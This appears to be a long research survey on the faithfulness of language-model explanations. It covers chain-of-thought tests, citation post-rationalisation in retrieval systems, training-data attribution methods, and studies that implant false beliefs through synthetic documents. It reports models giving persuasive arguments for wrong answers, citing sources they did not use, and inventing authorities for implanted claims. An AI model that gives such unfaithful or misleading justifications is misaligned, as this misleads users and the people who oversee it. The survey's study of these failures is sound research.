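In one experiment, Yang used four styles of prompt to get answers and explanations from GPT-4o-mini itself. Averaged over the four, the executor recovered 98.1% of the model's correct answers to school maths problems, but only 38.5% of those on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts from different places. Yang's explanation is that the steps can't contain all the facts the executor would need.

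The style of prompt could make a big difference to how much a model left out of its explanations, even when accuracy stayed about the same. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, ordinary chain of thought gave 71.5% correct answers, and a prompt that tells the model to plan first gave 70.0%. The executor recovered 95.8% of the correct answers with ordinary chain of thought, but only 45.7% with the plan-first prompt.

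Yang's test checks whether the stated steps are sufficient to reach the true answer, although Yang treats it as a check on faithfulness. A model that remembers an answer and then writes out the textbook method will pass, while one that makes a mistake and reports it accurately will fail, because the executor has to reach the true answer rather than the model's. Passing therefore shows only that the answer could have come from the stated steps, whereas Creswell and Shanahan's system requires the answer to come from them.

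### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Most people who read a justification can't run such tests, so they have to judge it by how convincing it is. But models can also write convincing justifications for wrong answers. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 to argue that the second-best answer to each of 500 commonsense questions was definitely correct. Online raters scored how convincing the answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average score rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

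The effect is clear only for GPT-4, and the starting scores are odd. Raters gave these scores before reading any explanation, so it should not have mattered which model wrote it, but the averages differ between models by up to 0.78 points, which is more than the largest effect. A second-best answer can also be fairly reasonable, so a reader who thinks better of it after reading an argument for it has not necessarily been fooled.

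In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue both for and against the same answers. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote that this answer is plausible because a bedroom is a private space, and also that it is implausible because people in many households share bedrooms. At most one of these arguments could be GPT-4o's own reason for its view of the answer, and possibly neither is.

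Palta and colleagues took 100 questions from two commonsense tests, each with one right and one wrong answer, and collected 3,000 new ratings of how plausible the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared these with earlier ratings made without any argument. A supporting argument raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one test and 0.45 on the other, but lowered those of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points. The researchers suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. Arguments against right answers lowered their ratings much more, by 1.39 and 1.08 points.

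*When AI Persuades* (2026) tested more than 200 participants with explanations designed to make people trust wrong outputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this study and one by Palta and colleagues as evidence that people often find a model's explanations persuasive even when its prediction is wrong.

The explanations in these studies were made to persuade, but most users see whatever the model or its developer provides by default. Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation on hard entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. They recruited people who had finished high school, expecting them to be able to follow an explanation but usually not to solve the problem. Participants, in five groups of about 25, judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for and against the answers.

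| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and R1's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. Their results for wrong answers support this only weakly. The trace did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, and the one-sided argument raised acceptance by about four percentage points, or roughly four judgments out of 100. Even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance.

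Participants in this study also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though V3 wrote the one-sided arguments and had no part in producing R1's answers.

Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. Those who saw only its prediction recovered from 27.5% of its wrong answers, while those who also saw an explanation from a language model recovered from 47.5%. Overall accuracy was 48.5% without the explanation and 72.5% with it. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check an argument, whereas Palod and colleagues deliberately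 chose problems that their participants couldn't check.

When people can't or don't check, the results are less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations appeared to make people rely more on the AI without improving their average accuracy. Experience with a bad assistant is only a limited safeguard. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an assistant still persuaded people 61% of the time after four errors in a row.

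*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's judgment tended to trust its reasoning even when the reasoning was flawed, and that omissions were the hardest errors to spot. This is a problem because a justification can be unfaithful without containing anything false if it leaves out the consideration that mattered, such as the agent's role as a neurologist.

### Reasons as arguments to weigh

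Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that self-explanations may well be unfaithful, but they think people can use them as arguments. In their medical example, the model presents the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor decides. They would also like different models to present competing views, to give people more to consider. A good argument is still good if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its output, so a doctor who can assess the evidence doesn't need to know about that process.

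This opinion paper reports no experiment of its own, and the existing evidence on showing people arguments for both sides is mixed. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But in Palta and colleagues' study, showing both sides lowered ratings of right answers by 0.75 and 0.65 points and barely changed ratings of wrong ones. More arguments may only make people less sure of what they already knew.

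Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", and that usefulness should complement faithfulness rather than replace it. Whether this conflicts with treating explanations as arguments depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation. The child's doctor can look up the 2008 study, see that it does not rule out an infection, and ignore the agent's citation, whatever the agent's actual reason for citing it.

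The agent's justification shows what could support its belief, but a hospital deciding whether to use the agent for other patients needs to know what does support it. If the agent cites the lack of a specific antibody but its role alone made it sceptical, it may stay just as sceptical about a child who has that antibody.

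## Tracing an answer to the documents the model was given

When a model cites a document from its prompt, researchers can test whether that document influenced the answer.

### How an answer gets its citations

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program picks a few passages that look relevant, and the model receives them in its prompt along with the question. The answer contains numbered markers that point to passages.

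*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to produce citation markers. A system can let the model answer from memory and then search for documents that agree with the answer. It can also show the model some documents before it answers, then run a separate search for passages to cite. In both cases, the citations can't show where the answer came from, because the system chose them without checking what the model had used.

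The model can also write the citation markers itself. Command R+, which Cohere trained to do this, predicts which passages are relevant and then which ones it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. These markers are a kind of self-explanation. They may be accurate, but nothing guarantees that, even if developers train a model to report which source it used.

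### Whether the document supports the claim

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely used definition of attribution. Under this definition, a statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s" is true.

In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies that he was 25. The reply can't be checked on its own, so the checker first rewrites it to say that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A Wikipedia passage supports this statement if it says he was born in February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968. It doesn't have to give his age, because the reader can work it out from the dates.

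How much background knowledge a reader may add is a matter of judgement. A passage that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only for readers who know that these films make up the trilogy. Under the definition, an answer also need not be true, so one that repeats a source's mistake is still attributable to that source.

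People do this work slowly, so developers often use a program such as an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic scorers with human judgements. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a scorer gives a randomly chosen supported claim a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

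One entailment model scored 0.90 on a dataset of short claims and only 0.53 on one with long answers. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, scored 0.69 on the short claims and 0.91 on the long answers. Answer length doesn't fully explain the entailment model's lower score, because the model came first on another set of long answers, with 0.80. The evidence in that set was short quotes, so long evidence may be the problem, but Ding and colleagues could not confirm this.

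They also tried Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model from Anthropic, as a judge. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on four datasets and never fell to chance, but it cost about a hundred times as much and gave no valid score for 15% of the items. They advise testing any scorer on human-labelled examples from the dataset where it will be used. These tests check only whether the document supports the claim.

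### Whether the document influenced the claim

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and a passage given to the model states that it is Berlin. The model might take the answer from the passage, or it might produce the answer from its training and then cite the passage because the two match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The answer and the citation look the same in both cases.

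A December 2024 paper proposed calling a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also in the model's prompt and causally affected the statement.

Under this definition, a citation must be correct to be faithful. If a model misreads a passage and cites it for the resulting mistake, the citation is unfaithful, even though it identifies the source of the mistake. It could still be a faithful explanation in Jacovi and Goldberg's broader sense. Anyone who wants to know why a model made a claim should therefore check whether the cited passage influenced the claim separately from whether it supports the claim.

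Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation on the assumption that adding irrelevant text should not change which passages a model cites for the same answer. They took questions that real users had asked and gave each to Command R+ with five passages. Then they added a phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone states no fact, so adding it does not justify citing that passage.

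The model repeated its earlier statement in 63 to 70% of cases. When the researchers pasted the phrase onto a random passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for passages it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

The paper's summary reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This figure comes from one model, one dataset and a condition designed to mislead the model, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The experiment does show that matching words can be enough to make a model cite a passage. It doesn't quite show that the answers came from memory, because the passage the model originally cited was still in the prompt. The model could have read the answer there and added a citation to the altered passage because it contained the same words.

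### Replacing a date in the passages

Wallat and colleagues also suggested that if someone changes the relevant information in a cited document, the model should either change its answer or reach it in another way. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) built a test around such changes in *Cited but Unused*. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and ask the question again. The model relied on the passages if it reports the false value, and on memory if it repeats the original.

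One question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The researchers changed the film's year in the passages from 1977 to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, still wrote that Jerry Reed played the character in *Smokey and the Bandit* (1977), and cited three passages. None of the passages still contained that year, so it must have come from the model's training. Reed's name could still have come from the passages, since the test only covers the value that the researchers replaced.

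When researchers changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967 in the source document, the same model wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. The date is absurd, but the citation was faithful.

The researchers excluded many answers. About 30% of answers in the main dataset contained no value they could replace. They also excluded cases where the value appeared in the question, because the model could have copied it from there. After the second run, they discarded answers that gave neither value, and answers that gave both without objecting to the source. Between 19 and 24% of the remaining cases gave no clear result, which would bias the rates if these cases differ from the rest.

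Some answers included both values and an objection. Qwen2.5-14B produced 140 of these, about a quarter of its total. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed too late and could be an error. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the rate at which this model answers from memory, from 13.3% to 20.0%.

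| Model | Weights | Claims with a clear result | From memory | Claims from memory that had a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 498 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 417 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 456 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 426 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 420 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 446 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

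The models cited passages for remembered values about as often as for values they had read, except for the two smallest, which often left out citations altogether. Larger Qwen models relied more on memory, though the difference is clear only between the smallest and the largest. All six models are small by current standards, and nobody has run this test on the leading commercial models.

The rates depend heavily on how strange the false value is. When the false dates were two to five years off, the rates were 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. When the dates were 120 to 200 years off, they rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. In one case, the altered passages dated the founding of the medieval Seljuk Empire to 1866, and the model sensibly kept to 1037. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their test partly measures how strongly a model resists contradictory evidence.

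Small oversights in the test can also distort its results. An early version changed the text of passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. If a model copied 2016 from the title, the test then counted it as answering from memory. Correcting this cut the measured rate of answers from memory for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

A deeper problem arises when a model already knows what the passage states, because either its memory or the passage could have produced the answer. Altering the passage so that the two disagree shows which one the model then follows, but it may have used the other for its original answer. Qwen2.5-7B could give the value without any passages for 220 of its claims, and it followed the altered passage for 191 of these. The test counts all 191 as coming from the passages, although memory alone could have produced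 the original answers. So the rate could be too low, even though strange dates push it up.

Abbas and colleagues also ran entailment models on the same claims, and these did no better than chance at distinguishing values the language model remembered from values it had read. Their explanation is that a language model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is sound for ordinary use but doesn't fit their own test, where the altered passages contradict the remembered values. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 remembered values appeared in the passage cited for it, and the main entailment model failed to detect this. A better entailment model might catch the wrong years in this test, but it still couldn't separate memory from reading when the passage and the answer agree.

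### Taking sentences away

A researcher can also delete text instead of changing it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the documents in the prompt into sentences, delete a random selection, and compute how probable the model's original answer is given the rest. After repeating this with at least 32 different selections, they fit the formula

logit P(answer) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

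Each v is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if not, and each w is that sentence's score. The fitting method favours formulas in which most scores are zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

In an invented example, b is −3 and only two sentences matter, with scores of 4 and 2. With both sentences present, the logit is 3 and the answer has a probability of about 95%. Removing the first sentence lowers the probability to about 27%, removing only the second lowers it to 73%, and removing both lowers it to 5%.

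In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Using 32 random selections of those sentences, the method found two that were mainly responsible for the answer. Deleting several sentences at once works better than deleting them one by one when two sentences state the same fact, because removing only one may change nothing, but some random selections leave out both.

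Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support it. Their method is contributive, so it can identify a sentence that the model misread. It can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. In their tests, it ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

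But nobody can delete the model's memory in this way. If a model knows a fact well, its answer may remain probable without the passages, even if it got the answer from them. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on claims from Qwen2.5-7B and got an AUROC of 0.507 for telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages, which is close to chance. They think this is because deleting a passage removes support for every possible value and doesn't force the model to choose between two of them.

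Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.79. But this mainly measures whether the model could already produce the value without the passages, and a model that could do so can still take it from the passages when they are provided.

### What happens inside the model

A model's activations may contain information about its sources that its answers don't reveal. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add a citation. In one prompt, they gave the model a sentence stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and asked it for the capital of Uganda. They ran each such prompt again with the relevant sentence replaced by an unrelated one of the same form. Then they copied some activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more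 or less likely to begin a citation.

The question is identical in both runs, yet copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks the name as having already occurred in the document, and that many later components combine this mark with other signals. The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences. They conclude that the model may trigger a citation by matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

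Their interventions are consistent with this account. When they amplified the relevant components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, while the correctness of its answers hardly changed. But they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much that process overlaps with the one that produces citations. The unrelated sentences were also random, so matching names was usually enough to tell a relevant document from an irrelevant one. A sentence about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would better test whether the model checks more than names. The detailed analysis covers only one model and prompts with a single document.

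In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it was using knowledge stored in its parameters or the text in its prompt. Earlier researchers had trained probes on prompts that contradict what the model knows. Brink and colleagues object that this confuses the source of an answer with how the model resolves a conflict.

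They avoided conflicts by making sure that only one source was available. They took names from Wikipedia passages and checked whether the model could recall each name without the passage. They removed the names it could recall, so that it had to remember them, and left in the names it couldn't, so that it had to read them.

On new examples of this kind, the best probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.96, a measure of accuracy that weights both sources equally and has a maximum of 1. Programs that saw only the text, not the activations, reached 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording revealed some of the answer but far from all of it. A simpler version of the probe was right 92% to nearly 100% of the time on two other sets of questions, where the researchers again had good reason to think that only one source was available.

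In the training examples, however, the model reads the name exactly when it is in the passage. A probe could therefore learn to detect that the answer is somewhere in the prompt. To test this, Brink and colleagues put the correct answer into an unrelated passage. The simpler probe's score fell to 0.724, still above chance, while a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541. The simpler probe seems to detect more than the presence of the answer, though it is easily misled.

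When the model could have answered from either memory or the passage, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. That might be right, but there is no independent way to check it because the correct labels for these cases are unknown.

### The neurologist's citation

The neurologist agent cites the 2008 study incorrectly, but the study could still have contributed to the agent's scepticism, even if the agent misread it or had only a misleading summary of it.

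If the neurologist's instructions summarise the study, as the paediatrician's do, a researcher could edit the summary to report a strong link between strep and flare-ups. An agent that still cited the study as a refutation would be relying on memory. If it now cited the study as evidence for an infection, it would have taken its description from the prompt. The researcher would then have to check whether the agent had also become less sceptical about the child. If it hadn't, it probably cited the study without basing its doubts on it, unless it also had another sufficient reason for them.

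Moore and colleagues gave all the agents a bulletin stating that the American Academy of Pediatrics had made sudden psychiatric syndromes triggered by infection a research focus. With the bulletin, the paediatrician agent went from sceptical at the first encounter to neutral at the third, and believed in the diagnosis by the fifteenth. Without it, the agent was still sceptical at the third encounter and neutral at the fifteenth, so some of this shift would have happened anyway.

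The neurologist was the only agent that did not change its position. A research focus is weak evidence about what made this child ill, so ignoring the bulletin may have been reasonable. The unchanged position is also consistent with a belief that came from the agent's role or from GPT-4o's training.

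## Tracing a belief to the training data

If the neurologist agent's scepticism came from GPT-4o's training, neither the prompt nor the weights contain a document that explains it. Every training text slightly adjusts many of the same weights, and nothing records which text caused which change.

A causal explanation would consist of the training examples that the model needed to form the belief. The direct way to find them is to delete an example, retrain the model from scratch and check whether the belief is gone. But large models learn from billions of documents, and each deletion would need its own training run. The result could also be misleading. If a thousand journal digests together led the model to doubt PANDAS, deleting any one of them would change almost nothing.

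### Estimating what one example did

Influence functions estimate how deleting a training example would affect a model, without retraining it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied this technique from statistics to machine learning.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss, which measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts example z. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that give the lowest average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra importance, ε, so that training minimises

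(1/n) Σ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the lowest point, the slope in every direction is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zⱼ, θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

Here ∇L is the gradient, a list with one slope for each weight. If ε changes, θ̂ has to move to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast it moves:

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, a table of how each slope of the average loss changes with each weight. Every example starts with an importance of 1/n, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. The predicted change in the weights is therefore (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

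The simplest case is a "model" with one weight, θ, fitted to the numbers 2, 4 and 9. With the loss ½(x − θ)², the best value of θ is their mean, 5. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1. Giving the 9 extra importance therefore raises θ at a rate of 4, and deleting it should shift θ by 4 × (−1/3), or about −1.33. But the mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so the true shift is −2.

The estimate falls short because it keeps H at 1, its value with all three numbers. Removing the 9 leaves only two, so the mean actually moves one and a half times as far as estimated. With a million numbers this error would be negligible, but language models introduce other errors. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, point out that most such methods assume a loss with a simple bowl shape, training that reaches the bottom, and no randomness during training. None of these assumptions holds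 for a modern language model. Estimates can differ from the results of actual retraining, and can depend on the model's depth or the order of its training data. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would also have 64 billion billion entries, far too many to compute, so researchers approximate it.

Calculating the true mean of 2 and 4 shows how far off the estimate was, but finding the true shift in a language model requires retraining it.

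To get from the weights to a particular output y, the method combines the two gradients:

influence of z on y = ∇L(y, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The score is high when learning from z moves the weights in a direction that also makes y more probable. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains that deleting an example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction if the score is positive and raise it if the score is negative. Koh and Liang tested their version on linear models and convolutional neural networks, and found the estimates useful even where the theory doesn't hold.

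### Text with the same words

A training document that contains the same words as an answer may be its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds such documents for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), in about four and a half seconds per answer. The search is fast because the researchers sorted every position in the collection alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

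OLMoTrace finds stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the long ones that contain rare words, and shows up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by the words they share with the whole conversation. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same phrase in web pages that a user could open and check.

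In another case, OLMo solved a competition maths problem, and the line calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 appears verbatim in its training data. OLMo may have memorized that line, but anyone who did the calculation correctly in standard notation could write the same one, so the match doesn't show which happened. Liu and colleagues warn users against treating the matching documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. Their evaluation measured the documents' relevance, and GPT-4o gave the top document an average score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

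Exact matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but in snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. The same problem arises when a model paraphrases a belief from its training data.

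*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. This breakdown may be weak evidence of where the decisions came from, because a decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning before it and so has fewer tokens to match.

### Text with a similar meaning

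Searching by meaning can find relevant training passages even when their wording differs from the model's answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model that sends its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts. For each part of an answer, the system averages the model's activations into one list of numbers. A small network converts this list into the format used by an index of about 11 billion passages from the training data, and a search returns the nearest passages.

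Madsen and colleagues state that they do not estimate the effect of deleting a passage, and call their method a proxy for influence. A different model built the index, so the distances partly reflect how that model represents similarity. A nearest-neighbour search also always returns passages, even if none made a difference. The language model being traced performed within about 10% of similar-sized ones trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This supports the claim that interpretable models can be competitive, but does not show whether the retrieved passages influenced the model.

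### Text that made the output more likely

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, introduced the term fact tracing for finding which training examples taught a model to make a particular factual assertion. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, attempted this on a large scale with TrackStar, a method that compares compressed gradients. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages of web text and scored every passage against each prediction, without first narrowing the search to passages containing relevant words.

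When the model completed "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of" with "Paris", the top passage said that David was a French painter born in Paris. Chang and colleagues found that many influential passages stated the relevant fact, but others raised the probability of the same output by reinforcing the model's general associations with that type of relation, or with common names and entities. Passages about other people born in Paris, for instance, could make "Paris" more likely without mentioning David. Influence and factual support aligned more closely in larger models and with more training. Even so, a perfect trace of the neurologist agent's scepticism might lead to passages in which neurologists doubt something else.

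*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, a method for finding the training passages that most influenced a text the model wrote. DABGO makes two altered copies of the model, one adjusted to make that text more probable and the other to make it less probable. It then measures how well each copy predicts every training passage. The passages whose scores differ most between the copies count as the most influential, on the hypothesis that a passage's influence on the text roughly equals the text's influence on the passage.

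The researchers trained two small models, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on old books from Project Gutenberg. To compare tracing methods, they took the passages each method ranked highest, trained the finished model on them for one more step, and measured how much the probability of the original output rose or fell.

| Method | Ranks passages by | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
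|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 1.6% | 8.9% | 42.9% | 42.8% |
| BM25 | Shared words | 159.1% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 104.4% |
| Gecko | Similar meaning | 43.5% | 14.5% | 127.5% | 258.5% |
| TrackStar | Estimated influence | 3.9% | 10.3% | 61.7% | 60.6% |
| DABGO | Estimated influence | 133.8% | 76.7% | 98.3% | 470.7% |

On Wikipedia, searching for shared words did about as well as DABGO. Matching text may therefore be a decent guess at influential text when the output repeats an encyclopaedia, though word matching worked much less well for the books. TrackStar's poor results don't refute Chang and colleagues' findings, because their model was far larger and Berdoz and colleagues ran TrackStar without one of its refinements.

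The test also favours DABGO because it makes nearly the same measurement as the method. DABGO slightly adjusts the model on the output and looks for passages that respond, while the test slightly adjusts the model on those passages and looks at the output. Neither examines what happened in training.

Berdoz and colleagues ran the proper check on four outputs of the Gutenberg model. They deleted each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the training set, and trained the model again. Removing the passages DABGO chose made the model worse at predicting its original output than removing those chosen by any other method. This is good evidence that DABGO found real causes of what the model wrote. But the model is very small, and some of its prose is hard to describe as expressing a belief, such as the clause "I lowered the flank of our way".

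DABGO needs two passes through all the training data, which is impractical for a large commercial model. It also scores passages one at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of a thousand digests that contain the same claim.

### Beliefs with a known cause

Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty of tracing a belief by training it into the model themselves. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and news stories that treat a false claim as true, and the researchers fine-tune another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 false claims, usually one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they used 40,000 invented documents and as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

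Slocum and colleagues tested for belief in the sense used in Section 2, as a pattern across many answers. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that it had just been fine-tuned on a false claim, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.

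The beliefs implanted by fine-tuning mostly survived when the model was challenged. When a persuasive prompt supplied the claim instead, the model used it in its work but often gave it up under challenge. Fine-tuning was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

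Slocum and colleagues also used probes. Those trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true. Probes trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ends. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and the probe may have relied on traces of that.

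These models are useful for testing explanations because researchers know where the false beliefs came from. The fine-tuned model says cakes bake at 450°F because it was trained on the invented documents, so a good tracing method should rank those documents above the web pages. Researchers can also compare the model with its version from before fine-tuning, which serves much the same purpose as the retrained model that is normally too expensive to produce. And they can check the model's explanation of its belief against the known cause. In the debates, the models defended their claims with supporting details from the invented world, apparently without any sign that it was made up.

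In an even clearer case, Sutradhar and Roger (2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims. They put the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt before each document. Then they put a new claim there and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. These beliefs held up less well under pressure than those from fine-tuning on a single claim.

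The fine-tuned model sometimes invented an authority for the new claim and dismissed the true fact as outdated. The claim came from the prompt, so the invented authority can't have been the model's source. Researchers could use such answers to test whether a method detects unfaithful explanations.

Implanted beliefs are probably easier to trace than ordinary ones. Tens of thousands of documents repeat a single claim at the end of training, whereas an ordinary belief may depend on passages scattered throughout the training data. A tracing method that fails on implanted beliefs is unlikely to be useful, but one that succeeds could still fail on an ordinary belief such as the neurologist agent's scepticism.

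### What the history leaves out

Suppose a student first learned from a teacher that smoking causes cancer, and later read the medical evidence. The teacher's claim explains why she first believed this, but the student would still believe it if she found out that the teacher had been guessing, because she now relies on the evidence.

A list of influential training examples might show that sceptical digests taught GPT-4o to doubt PANDAS, but it wouldn't show what the doubt now depends on. The model may have learned the conclusion directly and apply it to any patient with these symptoms, or it may have learned general standards of proof and apply them to each case. The same passages could teach both, since writers who doubt a diagnosis usually explain why.

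The cake example has this problem too. The invented documents include reasons for the higher temperature, and the model can repeat them. It would not hold the belief without the documents, but it might hold it just as firmly after someone refuted all those reasons. Testing this requires changing what the model is told about the reasons without changing its training. A developer who wants to remove the belief does need the list, because it shows which documents to delete or correct.

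### Who can trace a belief

OLMoTrace needs a model's training data but not its weights, and it runs on an ordinary server with a lot of storage. Influence methods usually need both the data and the weights. Few outsiders have both, because developers of commercial models typically publish neither, and some, like Meta with Llama, publish the weights but not the full training data.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied how an outsider with only the training data could trace a model's outputs. One option is to train a stand-in model on the same data and trace the stand-in's outputs instead. This worked reasonably well when the stand-in had the same general architecture as the original, even at a different size. It failed when the architecture was different, even when the researchers trained the stand-in to imitate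 the original's outputs.

They also got informative scores from untrained models. This saves a lot of computation, but it is slightly worrying for anyone interested in beliefs. An untrained model has no beliefs, so these scores must partly measure a relation between the texts themselves, such as similarity.

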